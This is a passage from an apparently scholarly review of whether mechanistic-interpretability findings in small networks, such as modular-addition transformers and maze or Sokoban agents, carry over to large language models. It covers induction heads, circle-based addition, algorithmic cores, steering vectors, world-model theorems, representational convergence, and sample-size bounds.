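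Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In most of the larger models, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads for how much better the model predicted the 500th token than the 50th. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar split in models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. Function-vector heads mattered more for learning from examples, and induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting later tokens.

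Yin and Steinhardt noticed that many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and speculated that models need to learn copying first. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a billion-parameter model with a loss that left out tokens an induction circuit could predict, which were 31.7% of the training tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than a normally trained model's. But on 34 tasks whose answers have to come from outside the prompt, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers removed examples that happened to have the same answer as the question, it did better than the normal model (22.1% against 15.1%).

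A model can therefore learn other tasks from examples without strong copying. The altered model still had a few weak induction heads, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn those tasks without any.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained almost completely how a one-layer transformer does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The network's numbers ran from 0 to 112 before wrapping back to 0.

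To add 9 and 5, place each number on a circle, 30° per hour, with 12 at 0°. The number 9 is then at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. It combines them using standard identities:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

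The result is the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The right answer gets 1, but its neighbours get 0.87, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such near ties make a single circle imprecise. The network therefore repeats the sum on other circles, where each step is a different angle, and adds the scores. With a second circle of 150° per hour, the scores become:

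| Answer | 30° circle | 150° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

No other answer scores above 0, so the right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five circles. Removing them reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing everything at other frequencies slightly improved its performance. A formula using only those five circles accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores.

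### Different algorithms in small networks

Even one-layer transformers don't always add this way. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms in transformers trained on modular addition. They called the one described above "clock" and the other "pizza", in which the network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The points for 9 and 5 are at 270° and 150°, so their average lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60° after a full turn, which is 2 o'clock. One network can also run several algorithms in parallel, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024).

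Both algorithms place numbers on circles and produce the same answers, so finding circles inside a network isn't enough to tell which algorithm it uses. The same problem arises in larger models.

There is a similar dispute over group operations, which include modular addition and the reordering of five objects, where "adding" two reorderings means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks represent each reordering as a matrix, multiply the matrices and choose the answer whose matrix best matches the product. Rotations on the clock are a simple case of this method. Networks from different training runs used different sets of matrices, and this was the researchers' main evidence for weak universality.

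Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on reorderings of five and six objects and described a different algorithm. In their account, the neurons respond to sets of reorderings called cosets, such as all those that move object 1 to place 3. If one reordering moves object 1 to place 3, and the next moves whatever is in place 3 to place 4, then object 1 must end up in place 4. Enough facts like this identify the answer. Both teams had extensive evidence from very small networks on the same task, yet they disagreed about the algorithm. Because this happened with networks of one hidden layer, a claim that a large model uses a particular algorithm needs a good deal of support.

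*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for modular addition. If a description is abstract enough, it may fit networks that differ in their details, but it will predict less about any one of them.

### How language models add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested whether GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B use the clock algorithm to add numbers from 0 to 99. All three models represented numbers on a helix made of several circles and a straight line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, which suits decimal notation, unlike the circles in Nanda and colleagues' network.

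To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers replaced its activation for one number with the helix's approximation of its activation for another. This had 86% of the effect of using the other number's real activation. They also found that attention heads move the two numbers' helices to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

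The evidence for the clock algorithm itself is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so they only hypothesise that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities. A pizza-like method could also produce a helix for the sum. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) offers a rival account, arguing that language models combine many rules of thumb. For example, it classifies one neuron as responding when the answer is between 4 and 6. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the field as divided between these two views. The views may be partly compatible, since neurons that each respond to a repeating pattern of answers could together form the circles.

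Months and weekdays are a better test of transfer because they wrap around. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by first calculating 6 + 8 = 14 in ordinary decimal arithmetic, then converting 14 to February. The model represents the months in a circle, so results from the small networks would suggest that it rotates around that circle instead.

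They showed this by exchanging activations between prompts. When they put the middle-layer activations for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Across these exchanges, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. The model also uses these neurons for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

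Llama therefore has a circle of months but doesn't use it to do the addition. Someone who knew only about the small-network result and this circle would have predicted the wrong mechanism. The small networks still helped, because Feucht and colleagues found the actual mechanism by looking for circles with other periods.

### Similar number representations, unequal use

The circles may come from the training text rather than from learning to add. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that transformers, other kinds of language model and older word vectors represent number tokens with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. The same patterns appeared even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, probably because writers favour round numbers.

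A repeating pattern in how a network represents numbers doesn't always let a linear probe read their last digits. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested them with such a probe. The transformer's results correspond to about 87% accuracy. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, had an even stronger repeating pattern, but the probe's accuracy was only about 10%, which is chance. In the LSTM, the average positions of numbers ending in 3 and in 4 differed, but the individual numbers were so scattered that the groups overlapped.

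Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a running total as a transformer's layers do, enabled the LSTM to acquire usable structure. Since a fairly small change in architecture had this effect, findings may transfer poorly between language models and small recurrent agents. This is also a reason to test such agents with more than one measure.

The training task also affects which representations a transformer develops. When transformers learned only to add numbers short enough to fit in one token, their representations varied with the random seed and the training algorithm. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the transformers consistently developed the same repeating patterns. A long number is split into three-digit tokens, so the model has to wrap around at 1,000 and carry, which seems to lead different networks to the same solution.

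### When two mechanisms count as the same

Sun and Toneva proposed a definition of a shared mechanism in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026). Under their definition, two descriptions of an algorithm are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every possible network, so they devised an approximate test that doesn't require a description of the algorithm.

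The test creates variants of each model by changing parts that play no role in the task. It then measures how often a model's representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer, and 1 if they are closer only half the time, in which case the test can't distinguish the two models.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks whose algorithms they had written by hand. All the algorithms checked whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms, so the test also detected partial similarity.

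They then studied indirect-object identification, a standard task in which a model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between them. Earlier analyses of the models' circuits had found the same division. On this task, Pythia-160M therefore seems to be a good stand-in for Pythia-2.8B, which has about 17 times as many parameters, while GPT-2 seems to be a poor one.

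This is among the best evidence that a finding from a small model can hold in a much larger one. But the Pythia models were also trained on the same text, which could make their representations similar for reasons unrelated to this task. To run the test, researchers also need to know which parts of a model are irrelevant, and here they knew this from the earlier circuit analyses, so the test can't yet replace studying the large model.

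### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, is more optimistic about agreement between families. The paper, first released in February 2026, argues that separately trained networks perform the same computation in a small part of their activation space, even when their weights have almost nothing in common. Schiffman calls this part the algorithmic core, and extracts it as follows:

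1. Run the network on many inputs. Record the activations at one layer in a matrix *H*, with one row per input, and subtract the average.
2. For each input, calculate how much a small change in each activation would change the outputs that matter for the task. Collect these sensitivities in a matrix *J*.
3. Decompose the product of the two: *HJ*ᵀ = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ. Large values in Σ mark directions that both vary between inputs and affect the output.
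4. Keep the strongest *r* directions. The core is the space spanned by the columns of *H*ᵀ*U*ᵣ.

Suppose that network A in the four-state example chooses its moves using only the first coordinate. The core is then that one axis, even though both coordinates vary. Schiffman checks whether the network can still do the task with only the core, and whether it fails when the core is removed.

Three one-layer transformers trained on sequences from a four-state random process each had a core of three dimensions out of 64. The cores lay in almost completely different directions, but a linear map converted one into another nearly perfectly. Cores near the output would be likely to match in this way however the networks computed their predictions. A network needs only three independent numbers to predict four possible next states, since the probabilities must add up to 1, and networks that all predict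 well must produce nearly the same three numbers.

In small transformers trained on modular addition, the cores performed rotations, consistent with the clock algorithm, but the rotations and their number varied between networks. With further training, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions as the networks added redundant copies of the same calculation. This again supports the view that networks share a principle but differ in the details.

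The main result for large models concerns subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "is" for "the key" and "are" for "the keys". Schiffman tested six language models, from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Qwen2.5, with 32 billion. In each one, a single axis in the later layers controlled the choice. The score was the probability that a plural sentence gets a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular one does, so 0.5 is chance:

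| Change to the activations | Score across the six models |
|---|---|
| Keep only the axis | At least 0.91 |
| Remove the axis | At most 0.25 |
| Reverse the axis | At most 0.10 |

For "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the axis cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The models also made agreement errors in free writing, with verbs that Schiffman hadn't used to find the axis. However, if removing the axis only deleted the information, the score should have been 0.5, not 0.25. After the removal, the models may have relied on the wrong noun, such as "cabinets".

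Positions along the axis also correlated between model families, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.94. But position closely tracks how strongly a model prefers a plural verb, so some of this agreement may only reflect the models' similar answers.

The axis also encodes only the result that the subject is plural, and leaves out most of the computation, including how the model computed which noun was the subject. Schiffman went further with indirect-object identification, extracting one core at the repeated name and another at the end of the sentence. When the first core changed, a linear map between the two predicted 77% of the change at the end. A map converted from another model still predicted 60% on average.

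These models included GPT-2 and Llama but not Pythia, so the result doesn't contradict Sun and Toneva. It suggests that models look more alike when researchers describe their computation in a few dimensions than when they compare whole circuits. To extract a core, researchers must first choose the task and the relevant outputs, which is easy for a verb ending and much harder for something like deception. Schiffman acknowledges that showing that a core is necessary, sufficient and controllable doesn't fully describe a mechanism.

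### A method from a maze agent

The clearest transfer from a reinforcement-learning agent to language models is a method. In 2023, Turner and colleagues studied a convolutional agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. They made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese.

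When they subtracted this vector from the activations as the agent ran, it often ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. Turner and other colleagues soon applied the same idea to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They took the difference between its activations for "Love" and "Hate" and added it while the model continued another prompt, which made the text more affectionate. Researchers have since used such steering vectors in many language models, although a vector from one model usually has to be converted for use in another.

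The maze agent gave researchers a method, taking the difference between two sets of activations, but no information about what a language model represents. The method works whenever that difference isolates something the network uses, which can be true of networks that have nothing else in common. The agent may not have been essential, since Subramani and colleagues had already steered a language model in 2022 with vectors found by a different method. Subtracting activations has still proved durable. Schiffman found that the agreement axis largely overlaps with the direction obtained by contrasting singular and plural prompts.

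A method can work in a large model and show that a small model's finding doesn't hold there, as the search for circles did with months in Llama. Methods and findings therefore have to be counted separately. The table's last column rates the evidence for the outcome described, even when that outcome is a failure to transfer.

| Finding or method | Small system | Large system | What transferred | Strength of evidence |
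|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads copy repeated text | Two-layer transformers | Language models up to 7 billion parameters | The finding | Strong |
| Induction heads drive in-context learning | Small transformers without MLPs | Models of 1 to 7 billion parameters | Only part: they help with later tokens, but other heads matter more for learning from examples | Strong, from removal experiments |
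| Numbers lie on circles | One-layer transformers | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | The general form, with different periods | Strong |
| Clock algorithm for addition | One-layer transformers | The same three models | Possibly the algorithm | Moderate to weak, as the key step is missing |
| Rotation for sums that wrap around | One-layer transformers | Llama-3.1-8B, on months, weekdays and hours | Not the algorithm, but the search for circles was useful | Strong, in one model |
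| Mechanism for indirect objects | Pythia-160M | Pythia-2.8B | The finding, though not between Pythia and GPT-2 | Moderate |
| Extraction of algorithmic cores | One- and two-layer transformers | Six language models up to 32 billion parameters | The method | Strong for control of verb agreement, weaker for a shared mechanism |
| Steering with a difference of activations | Maze agent | GPT-2 XL and later models | The method | Strong |

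## Why separately trained networks might share structure

When a finding carries over from a small transformer to a large one, the reason could be their common design, their similar training text or the task itself. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep-learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. Any of these could make two networks alike. A small agent and a language model both learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, but they usually have little else in common. They are therefore more likely to share structure if it comes from the learning rule than if it comes from the architecture, data or task.

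### Tasks that require a world model

If a task is impossible without certain information, every network that does it well must have that information, whatever its design. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind. It defines a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in one state leads to a given next state. A map of the current situation alone would not qualify, because it leaves out what each action does.

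The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities don't change over time, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the whole state, takes a goal as part of its input, and chooses actions by a fixed rule without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

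The agent also has to be competent. On every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate *P̂* for every transition, with

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose *P* is 0.5 and the agent is only guaranteed to do half as well as possible, so δ = 0.5. The error is at most 0.14 for goals of depth 51 and 0.07 for goals of depth 201. In a maze where moves never fail, *P* is always 0 or 1, so the error is zero.

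The proof shows how to infer probabilities from the agent's choices. In a maze with an icy square, for example, moving right might work 70% of the time. The agent has to try the move ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two ways to succeed, either by having at most *r* tries work or by having more than *r* work.

| *r* | Chance of at most *r* | Chance of more than *r* | Better choice |
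|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than *r* |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than *r* |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most *r* |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most *r* |

A perfect agent switches its choice at *r* = 7, which shows that the move works about 70% of the time. An agent with δ = 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8. It would not switch at 5 or 9, because it would be accepting a 15% chance of success when 85% was available. More tries give a more precise estimate of the probability, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model.

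Richens and colleagues tried a version of this, recovering a world model from agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents broke the theorem's assumptions, since at every depth they failed completely on some goals. The recovered world model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities if its goals concern only the next state. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat, which controls a room's temperature by switching the heating on below a set point and off above it, without needing to predict how the temperature will change.

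### Agents that make mistakes or see only part of the world

Many agents choose actions partly at random, and few see everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to both cases and showed that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires δ to be below 0.5, because at 0.5 an agent can meet the standard by guessing. On the icy square, an agent that tosses a coin between the two options succeeds half the time whatever *r* is. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser meets the standard without knowing anything about the ice.

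Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the demand for competence on every goal with one for competence on average. The agent bets on whether some outcome will follow a sequence of actions. Its regret is the share of the best achievable success rate that it loses:

regret = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

where *w* is how often it picks the worse bet and *m* is the distance between the outcome's probability and ½. For an outcome with a probability of 0.9, a regret of 5% means that the agent bets wrongly less than 6% of the time. For an outcome with a probability of 0.51, an agent that always bets wrongly has a regret of only 4%. Competence therefore requires an agent to know about likely and unlikely outcomes, but not about near coin-flips.

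The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door at the end is open with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, depending on a switch the agent passed earlier. An agent whose memory is the same in both corridors has to bet the same way in both, and its regret averages 44%, so a competent agent must remember the switch.

Nayebi also compared pairs of agents. If two agents have almost no regret on the same bets, and neither remembers more than the bets require, then their memory states correspond one to one. This result comes closest to proving that separately trained networks share structure, but the correspondence can be arbitrarily complicated.

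### What the theorems leave open

Two networks can correspond one-to-one and still have different geometry. In the four-state example, let network E place states 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, at positions 0, 2, 3 and 1. Each position identifies one state, so E corresponds perfectly, in the theorem's sense, to network A, the square. But their RSA score is −0.58, because E puts opposite corners of the square next to each other.

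The theorems also don't show where in a network the information is. Richens and colleagues calculate the world model from the agent's choices, not its activations, so it could be spread over many layers in a form that no linear probe can read. The theorems don't establish that the agent uses a world model to plan, either.

More basically, the original theorem doesn't cover most of the small agents in this literature. The Sokoban agent has one kind of goal, and a box pushed into a corner can't come out again, so some states can't be reached from others. The maze agents trained with DQN and PPO each learned to reach a single place. An agent with one narrow goal can succeed through good habits without representing much of the rest of its environment. The theorem therefore didn't guarantee the plans and maps that researchers have found in such agents.

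A language model takes instructions as input, which makes it more like the agents in the theorem, but the guarantee would apply only to environments where the model succeeds at many long goals. The task explanation predicts that an agent and a language model will share information about a maze if both can reach many different places in it. It makes no prediction about mazes that only one of them can solve.

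### Hard tasks with few solutions

Task difficulty may also make separately trained networks more alike. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) develops the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can do it, so any two that succeed are likely to be similar. It measures difficulty at a layer by *m*, the smallest number of neurons in that layer whose nonlinear effect the network needs.

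Their first theorem concerns networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a linear map converts one network's representation into the other's at two successive layers, then at least *m* neurons in the earlier layer must match individually, apart from scale, where *m* is the smallest number of neurons the task requires in that layer. For example, if a layer has 100 neurons and the task requires at least 60, at least 60 will match. The neurons must match because each ReLU neuron puts a kink in the network's output where its input crosses zero. A linear map can't create or remove a kink, so the later layers can agree only if both networks have their kinks in the same places.

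The second theorem shows that if two networks match up to a linear map at their last layer, the match extends back through each earlier layer, as long as neither network has redundant neurons. The only exceptions require weights that a random choice would never produce. In transformers, the residual streams match only up to a linear map, while individual MLP neurons and attention heads can match directly.

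Networks that match in this way can still get different similarity scores. If network A in the four-state example had nine copies of the neuron for its first coordinate, it would contain the same information, but its CKA with the original would fall from 1 to 0.78.

Real networks may not satisfy the theorems' conditions. Yamins and Nayebi say the assumption that networks have no redundant neurons still needs testing, and Schiffman's small transformers became more redundant with further training. Fu and colleagues give some support to the general idea, finding that networks represented numbers more similarly when they had to add longer ones. For an agent and a language model, the bigger obstacle is that the second theorem starts with a match at the last layer, which then spreads backwards. The two usually have no such match, because one outputs moves and the other outputs words. The theorem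 might apply if both had to name the next move in the same difficult puzzle.

### Shared data and shared architecture

Language models may share structure because they train on much of the same text and learn the same regularities from it. The repeating patterns in how they represent numbers may be an example. A maze agent trains on no text, so if shared text is the main cause of the similarity, language models should resemble one another far more than any of them resembles the agent, even on mazes that they all solve.

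Even so, the maze can give both networks the same statistics. An agent that wanders through a maze and a language model that reads a record of the walk both encounter neighbouring places one after the other. Researchers could check this by counting how often each pair of places appears together and comparing the counts with each network's internal structure. If the counts resemble both networks as closely as the networks resemble each other, these statistics may be all that the networks share.

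Architecture can produce agreement without any learning, as the high CKA between untrained transformers shows. It can also affect what a network learns, as residual connections did in Fu and colleagues' LSTM. If shared architecture explains shared structure, language models should match the usual convolutional or recurrent agents poorly, and match transformers such as Leela or Fang and Rajan's maze agent better. The effect of the learning rule is harder to isolate because nearly all these networks are trained by gradient descent.

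### Varied training

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) examined an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. Hilton and colleagues found features in the agent that people could interpret, and concluded that this depended on the generated levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that agents become more interpretable as their training environments become more varied. As evidence, they measured how interpretability was related to generalization.

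Varied training may lead networks to learn general features, because an agent trained on only a few levels can memorise them, while one trained on thousands needs features that apply everywhere, such as an enemy detector. If so, an agent trained on many environments should be more like a language model, which learns from extremely varied text, than an agent trained on a single maze. But two networks can both have features that people can interpret without having the same features. The training also has to vary the things that matter to the task. The CoinRun agent that learned the wrong goal was trained on levels where the coin's position never changed.

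The effects of variety and difficulty are hard to separate. A network that has to handle many levels also has a harder task, so Yamins and Nayebi's theory would predict more agreement between networks because of the difficulty rather than the variety.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis treats differences between networks mainly as a sign that some of them haven't yet learned enough. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues disagree in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026). In biology, an organism's "umwelt" is the part of the world that matters to it, given what it can sense and do. Bosch and colleagues argue that a bee, which sees ultraviolet light but not red, would not develop human representations even with a bigger brain and more data.

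One proposal is that systems develop similar representations where their constraints overlap and different ones where they don't. For a neural network, the constraints include its architecture, training data and objective. Vision models, language models and human brains may then have similar representations simply because people took the photographs, wrote the text and chose the tasks. Most studies cover only a small, human-centred range of possible networks.

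On this view, a maze agent and a language model should share only some of their internal structure. Bosch and colleagues note that sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, though they provide very different information. Similarly, the two networks might share a representation of walls, since both need to represent where the agent can't go. A language model's representation of what walls are made of would have no counterpart in the agent.

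The hypothesis also predicts that differences between networks will be systematic. Errors would vary from network to network, whereas differences due to constraints should recur whenever researchers train another network under the same conditions. The contrast between DQN and PPO maze agents seems to be due to constraints, because it comes from their objectives.

The hypothesis can explain almost any result, which is its weakness. Nobody has an independent measure of how much two systems' constraints overlap, so researchers can easily attribute agreement to overlap after finding it. Bosch and colleagues' evidence also comes mostly from animals, people and vision networks. They propose training networks on much stranger data and objectives to see which ones cluster together, which would be a fairer test. Small agents would be a good addition because their data and objectives are already unusual.

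### Convergence among networks that predict an environment

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether a shared task makes networks converge. The researchers trained networks to predict what would happen in five simulated environments, including a maze and an object-pushing task. In each network, a fixed image encoder turned pictures into features, and a six-layer transformer learned to predict the next picture's features from recent pictures and actions. The networks differed only in their encoders. Six of the seven encoders were transformers (four sizes of DINOv2, plus SigLIP and MAE), and the other was ResNet18, a convolutional network.

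The researchers measured each predictor's neighbour overlap with a reference, the predictor for the smallest DINOv2. For SigLIP and MAE, overlap rose in most environments over ten passes through the training data. The encoders' own similarity doesn't explain this rise, because overlap between predictors after one pass was usually lower than between the encoders, and it often recovered later without the predictors becoming more like their own encoders. Each predictor also had a different target, its own encoder's features. The shared environment therefore seems to have made the networks more similar, although overlap did not keep rising steadily in longer training.

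Li and colleagues also connected the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, using small trained networks as adapters. A planning program using these hybrids succeeded 72–90% of the time in the maze. In an environment called Wall, the two hybrids that began with the MAE predictor succeeded at most 2% of the time, although the original MAE model succeeded more than half the time. Networks can therefore be competent in the same environment without having interchangeable layers.

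The predictor for ResNet18 never became similar to the others, which the researchers attribute to the difference between convolutional networks and transformers. This is doubtful because all the predictors were transformers. ResNet18 also led to the worst planning in four of the five environments, so its predictor may have remained different because it hadn't learned the environment well enough, as the task explanation would predict.

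### Common dimensions in 162 vision models

The broadest comparison of causes is *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* by Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026). For each of 162 models, they calculated the similarity between every pair of 22,248 photographs of objects and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. One dimension might be high for animals, and another for red things. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models, with 0 as the chance level.

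The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model typically agreed at about 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions were far from identical across models. People who looked at the photographs could interpret nearly all the highly universal dimensions but only 22% of the least universal ones. The highly universal dimensions were mostly about kinds of object. Dimensions from untrained networks scored close to zero, so architecture alone can't account for the universal dimensions.

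Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality. Among 64 models trained to classify the same images, architecture had no significant effect. Size and accuracy were almost uncorrelated with universality, and training on a larger version of the dataset made no difference.

Their own results suggest a weaker conclusion about objectives and data. Among models with the same architecture and images, the kind of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in universality, which was highest for object and scene recognition. Two other comparisons of objectives, with only nine and ten models, found large differences that weren't statistically significant. A model trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half the score of otherwise identical models trained on varied objects. This is some support for a link between varied training data and shared structure, but it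 comes from only four models.

The results also don't decide between the Platonic and Umwelt hypotheses. Mahner and colleagues suggest that universal dimensions may reflect the visual world itself. But models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting which objects people find similar, and further training on human judgments increased universality in eight of nine models, as one would expect if the models share a human point of view. They acknowledge that their models are mostly designed for tasks that people find useful. A network trained only to navigate mazes would be a better test of whether the same dimensions appear in models not designed for such tasks.

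### Predictions that could separate the explanations

More than one of these explanations may be right, but controlled experiments could show how much each contributes. Researchers could compare an agent with a language model on the same mazes, using a calibrated similarity score, and then change one thing at a time while keeping both networks about equally successful. The table shows how each change should affect the score under each explanation.

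The Umwelt hypothesis predicts many of the same effects as the others because it counts architecture, data and objectives as constraints. It mainly conflicts with the Platonic hypothesis, and the best way to test between them is to make both networks larger and more capable without making their tasks more alike. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that the match between the networks' internal structures will keep improving, while the Umwelt hypothesis predicts that it will level off.

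| Change | Task | Data | Architecture | Variety | Umwelt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the agent to reach any place in the maze, not just one | Better match | No change | No change | No change | Better match |
| Train the agent on written mazes instead of pictures | No change | Better match | No change | No change | Better match |
| Replace a convolutional agent with a transformer | No change | No change | Better match | No change | Better match |
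| Vary how the training mazes look, but not their routes | No change | No change | No change | Better match | No clear prediction |
| Compare untrained transformers instead of trained ones | Near chance | Near chance | As good as after training | Near chance | Worse than after training |

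## How much a few cases can show

Explaining why networks share structure requires evidence that they do. For small agents, most of the evidence comes from a handful of trained networks.

| Agent | Architecture | Training signal | Networks analysed | Evidence | Same test in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agents (Halvagal and colleagues) | Convolutional | Reward, through DQN or PPO | One of each in the main maze | Similarity scores | Yes, in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on a smaller maze |
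| Sokoban agent (Bush and colleagues) | Convolutional and recurrent | Reward | One, with others in appendices | Probes and interventions | No |
| Sokoban agents (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Convolutional and recurrent | Reward | One in detail, four more checked | Weights and interventions | No |
| Maze transformers (Fang and Rajan) | Transformer | Optimal actions | One for each kind of maze | Probes and blocked attention | No, only a parallel finding |
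| Leela (Jenner and colleagues) | Transformer | Results of earlier searches | One | Probes and interventions | No |

These networks are easy to overcount. Bush and colleagues average their results over five probes, each trained with a different random seed but all on the same agent. Their appendices also report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent of a different design and in a similar agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They still consider it unanswered whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment".

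Fang and Rajan trained ten networks on each kind of maze, using five seeds at each of two training settings. Their main results cover only the best network for each kind. Studying the best network is a reasonable way to find out how a good agent works, but it is poor evidence of how often that mechanism arises. If two mechanisms are possible and one works slightly better, choosing the best network will favour that mechanism even if it appears in only one run out of ten.

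Taufeeque and colleagues made the most thorough check. Their first agent had 38 channels that each represented movement in a single direction, and an automatic labelling method found 28 to 36 such channels in each of the other four. They are less consistent about the competition between routes, which they report in "most" of the networks in one place and in all of them in another.

### What a run of successes rules out

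Suppose that a share *p* of all the networks trained in a certain way lack some property. If a researcher trains *n* of them independently, the chance that every one has the property is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The largest *p* that still gives this result a 5% chance is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound on the share that lack the property.

| Networks tested, all with the property | Share that could still lack it |
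|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 38 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |

If all five Sokoban agents have the same mechanism, up to 45% of agents trained in the same way could still lack it. If one of the five lacked it, that bound would rise to 66%, so it matters whether "most" means four or five. The bound applies only to agents of the same design trained in the same way on Sokoban, not to transformers or to Sokoban agents trained by imitation.

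The table's only matched test for language models covers a single model. With one success, the bound is 95%, so the test shows that a language model can group places by their best move but gives almost no information about how many do.

### Networks with a shared history

The calculation assumes that the networks are independent samples, which language models seldom are. Models in one family share a design, training code and much of their training text, and different families are trained on many of the same web pages. If one model in a family has a property, the others probably have it too, so testing them adds little evidence.

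Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Their usual correction gives an effective sample size of

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of models in each family and ρ measures how alike the members of a family are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (all the same). Twelve models from three families of four count as 12 if ρ is 0, but as about 3.5 if ρ is 0.8 and as 3 if ρ is 1. Putting 3.5 into the earlier formula gives a bound of roughly 57% instead of 22%.

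Nobody knows ρ for most properties, and it probably varies from one property to another. It seems to be high for the circuits that identify indirect objects. Sun and Toneva found that these circuits match well within the Pythia family and within the GPT-2 family, but hardly at all between the two.

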